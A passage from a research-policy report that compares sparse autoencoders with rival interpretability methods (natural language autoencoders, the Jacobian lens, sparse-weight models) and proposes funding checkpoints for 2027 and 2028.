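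Like sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders aim to work without labels and produce something people can read. They don't assume that concepts are directions or that only a few are active at once, so they could in principle succeed where those assumptions fail. However, they describe what an activation contains without explaining how the model computed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method a complement to existing techniques, and used an attribution graph to check one of their findings.

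### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and co-workers at Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't require training a dictionary or a verbaliser. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation is likely to make the model say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation h would affect the final activations at the same token and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, then apply it to any activation from that layer:

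word scores = softmax(W_U × norm(J h))

W_U is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The function norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The lens averages a direction's effects across prompts, so it identifies directions with a fairly consistent link to a word and can miss those whose effect depends on context. If a direction raises the score for "Texas" by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on three prompts, its average effect is 0.4. If it raises the score by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, the average is zero. Work by Hoang and colleagues on SAE latents suggests that context-dependent directions may be common.

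The resulting word lists can reveal assessments that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as recognition of a bug in code. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the patterns the lens identified, Claude still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

The most impressive evidence is a prediction about training that came true and was novel by Lakatos's criteria. If a model reasons using representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different when interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the same situations without the interruption, and removing the corresponding representations largely reversed the improvement.

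It is also a success for much of the hard core of SAE research. Gurnee and co-workers replace the SAE but still treat activations as sums of a few active linear features. Their word directions are a subset of those features. Most of the model's features lie outside that subset, and each direction corresponds to a single token. Results from roughly the first third of the layers are also mostly unreadable. The lens is therefore a poor candidate for explaining all the activity that SAEs miss, but it is easy to try on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small example on an open model.

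### Models with sparse weights

OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao took a different approach in November 2025 by training models that should be easier to understand from the start. They forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. To explain a behaviour, they removed every part of the model that the behaviour did not need. For simple tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar prediction loss. One circuit closed quoted text in Python with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head copied the type from the opening mark.

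Bricken and colleagues had given up on redesigning models to limit how many neurons were active at once. Gao's team restricted the connections between neurons instead, which worked better. Researchers can often understand the resulting models by studying individual neurons, without searching for hidden directions. The approach still relies on sparsity and on the hope that people can understand a model's parts.

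Gao's team estimated that, with this restriction, its models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The team also struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A clear circuit in a sparse model doesn't show how an existing model such as GPT-4 performs the same task, and the team had only preliminary results from connecting sparse models to existing ones.

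None of these rivals has yet displaced SAEs in Lakatos's sense. Parameter decomposition comes closest as a theory, because it avoids a known fault and suggests why SAEs partly succeed, but researchers have not shown that it works on a large model. Natural language autoencoders are the strongest competitor for discovery. The Jacobian lens may be a better way to pursue some of the programme's own assumptions.

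### What the people involved recommend

Google DeepMind's team decided that the field had over-invested in SAEs, which implies that fewer people should work on them but not that everyone should stop. agarriga considers the later loss of interest an overcorrection. He calls SAEs humanity's best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and thinks that fully understanding a model requires finding those concepts. SAEs get high interpretability scores even on models with random weights. He blames this mainly on poor automatic descriptions, which should improve as AI gets better at writing them.

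Some of his proposed improvements would use information from earlier tokens or reinforcement learning to choose which latents fire. They may help, but Engels and colleagues gained little by searching for better combinations of existing latents. He also suggests that SAEs may start working once researchers find a better theory of how models represent concepts. One candidate treats concepts as points between extreme examples rather than as directions. Supporting that work would mean funding a replacement for the programme's present hard core.

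Anthropic continues to use SAEs alongside newer methods. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. It describes the results as preliminary. Anthropic's continued use shows that its researchers find SAEs convenient, but it is weak evidence that SAEs would outperform other methods in a fair comparison.

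Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the whole bottom-up approach was mistaken. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. Because a model's weights can take up terabytes, they doubt that anyone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph. They add that any summary short enough to understand would probably omit the rare cases in which AI is most dangerous. They recommend reducing the resources for mechanistic interpretability in line with its record, but not stopping it.

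This argument works better against the hope of a complete explanation than against explanations of particular behaviours. We can explain why it rained yesterday without describing the whole atmosphere. Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, finds and changes patterns across many neurons. Like SAE research, it usually assumes that these patterns are directions, but it does not try to list every concept.

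In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years (by 2030–2035). His forecast does not depend on SAEs in particular. Hendrycks and Hiscott contrast their view with his, replying that a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active without tracing a thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison suits their own approach better.

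Many of these positions are compatible because what one researcher or lab should work on is a separate question from how the field should divide its effort. agarriga can reasonably work on better SAEs because he sees ideas that others have neglected, and Google DeepMind can reasonably leave because its researchers think they can contribute more elsewhere. A funder has to ask whether one more SAE project would add more than one of the first few projects on a rival approach. After three years of heavy investment in SAEs, a new design that improves familiar scores often won't. Work on why SAEs trained from different random seeds disagree still may, since it would remain relevant under most rival approaches.

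### Computing costs and replacement models

A trained SAE takes little computing power to run. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a whole 10,000-token transcript would require it to write five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore don't think it could run on every token during a large model's training, whereas SAEs or linear probes might. Training a natural language autoencoder also takes a lot of computing power. For a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning stage alone took 576 GPU-hours (16 high-end GPUs for a day and a half).

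These figures are a reason to use SAEs for searching large numbers of transcripts, especially where a dictionary already exists. Google DeepMind has paid for Gemma Scope 2, so outside researchers can test ideas on those models without repeating the expense. This is a good reason to keep the dictionaries available and study them, but a weaker reason to train another large set, which would compete with other work for computers and researchers.

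The pace of AI development reduces the value of any tool that fits only one model. Anthropic trained its best-known SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and by 2026 it was auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Developers may replace a model before researchers have properly studied its dictionary, which can take years. Methods that researchers can quickly apply to a new model, such as the Jacobian lens, therefore have an advantage. Parameter decomposition is further from practical use, because nobody has yet applied it to a model as large as these Claude models.

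### Checkpoints for 2027 and 2028

Funders could answer Feyerabend by setting dates and conditions in advance. The checkpoints below are this report's own proposal. They also cover two of the rivals, because it would be unfair to require results only from SAE research.

| Date | Condition | If researchers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | SAEs with at least 32,000 latents, trained from different seeds, share 70% of their latents by Paulo and Belrose's test. The comparable figure in their study was 42%. The design must not force the SAEs to share directions. | Stop funding work that treats individual latents as a model's true units. |
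| December 2027 | In audits of 20 models with different hidden behaviours, adding an SAE raises the success rate by at least 10 percentage points over the same tools without it. | Use existing SAEs for discovery, but stop training large new ones for it. |
| December 2027 | Natural language autoencoders get at least 90% of their specific, checkable claims right on new text. | Use their descriptions only as ideas to test by other means. |
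| June 2028 | Parameter decomposition works on a model with a billion parameters, without splitting, and with a KL divergence below 1 after 160 steps of the damage search. | Keep funding it as a small research bet, not as a replacement for SAEs. |
| December 2028 | On 100 randomly chosen prompts, attribution graphs correctly predict the results of interventions at least half the time, and 10 percentage points more often than graphs made from neurons. | Keep the graphs for case studies and move money for general circuit tracing to rivals. |

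In the proposed audits, an agent would make 16 attempts on each of 20 models, or 320 attempts, with each set of tools. If the attempts were independent and about half succeeded, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so a gain of 10 points would be fairly convincing. Attempts on the same model are not fully independent, so researchers should also check that the gain isn't concentrated in a few models. They should publish the prompts, tools and scoring rules before they start.

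The exact thresholds are debatable, and a team that reaches 68% agreement between seeds will understandably ask for another year. Funders could grant one extension if the team first publishes a new prediction that would test its explanation of the shortfall against a rival one. If that prediction also fails, funders should spend the money elsewhere, though individual researchers could continue without it.
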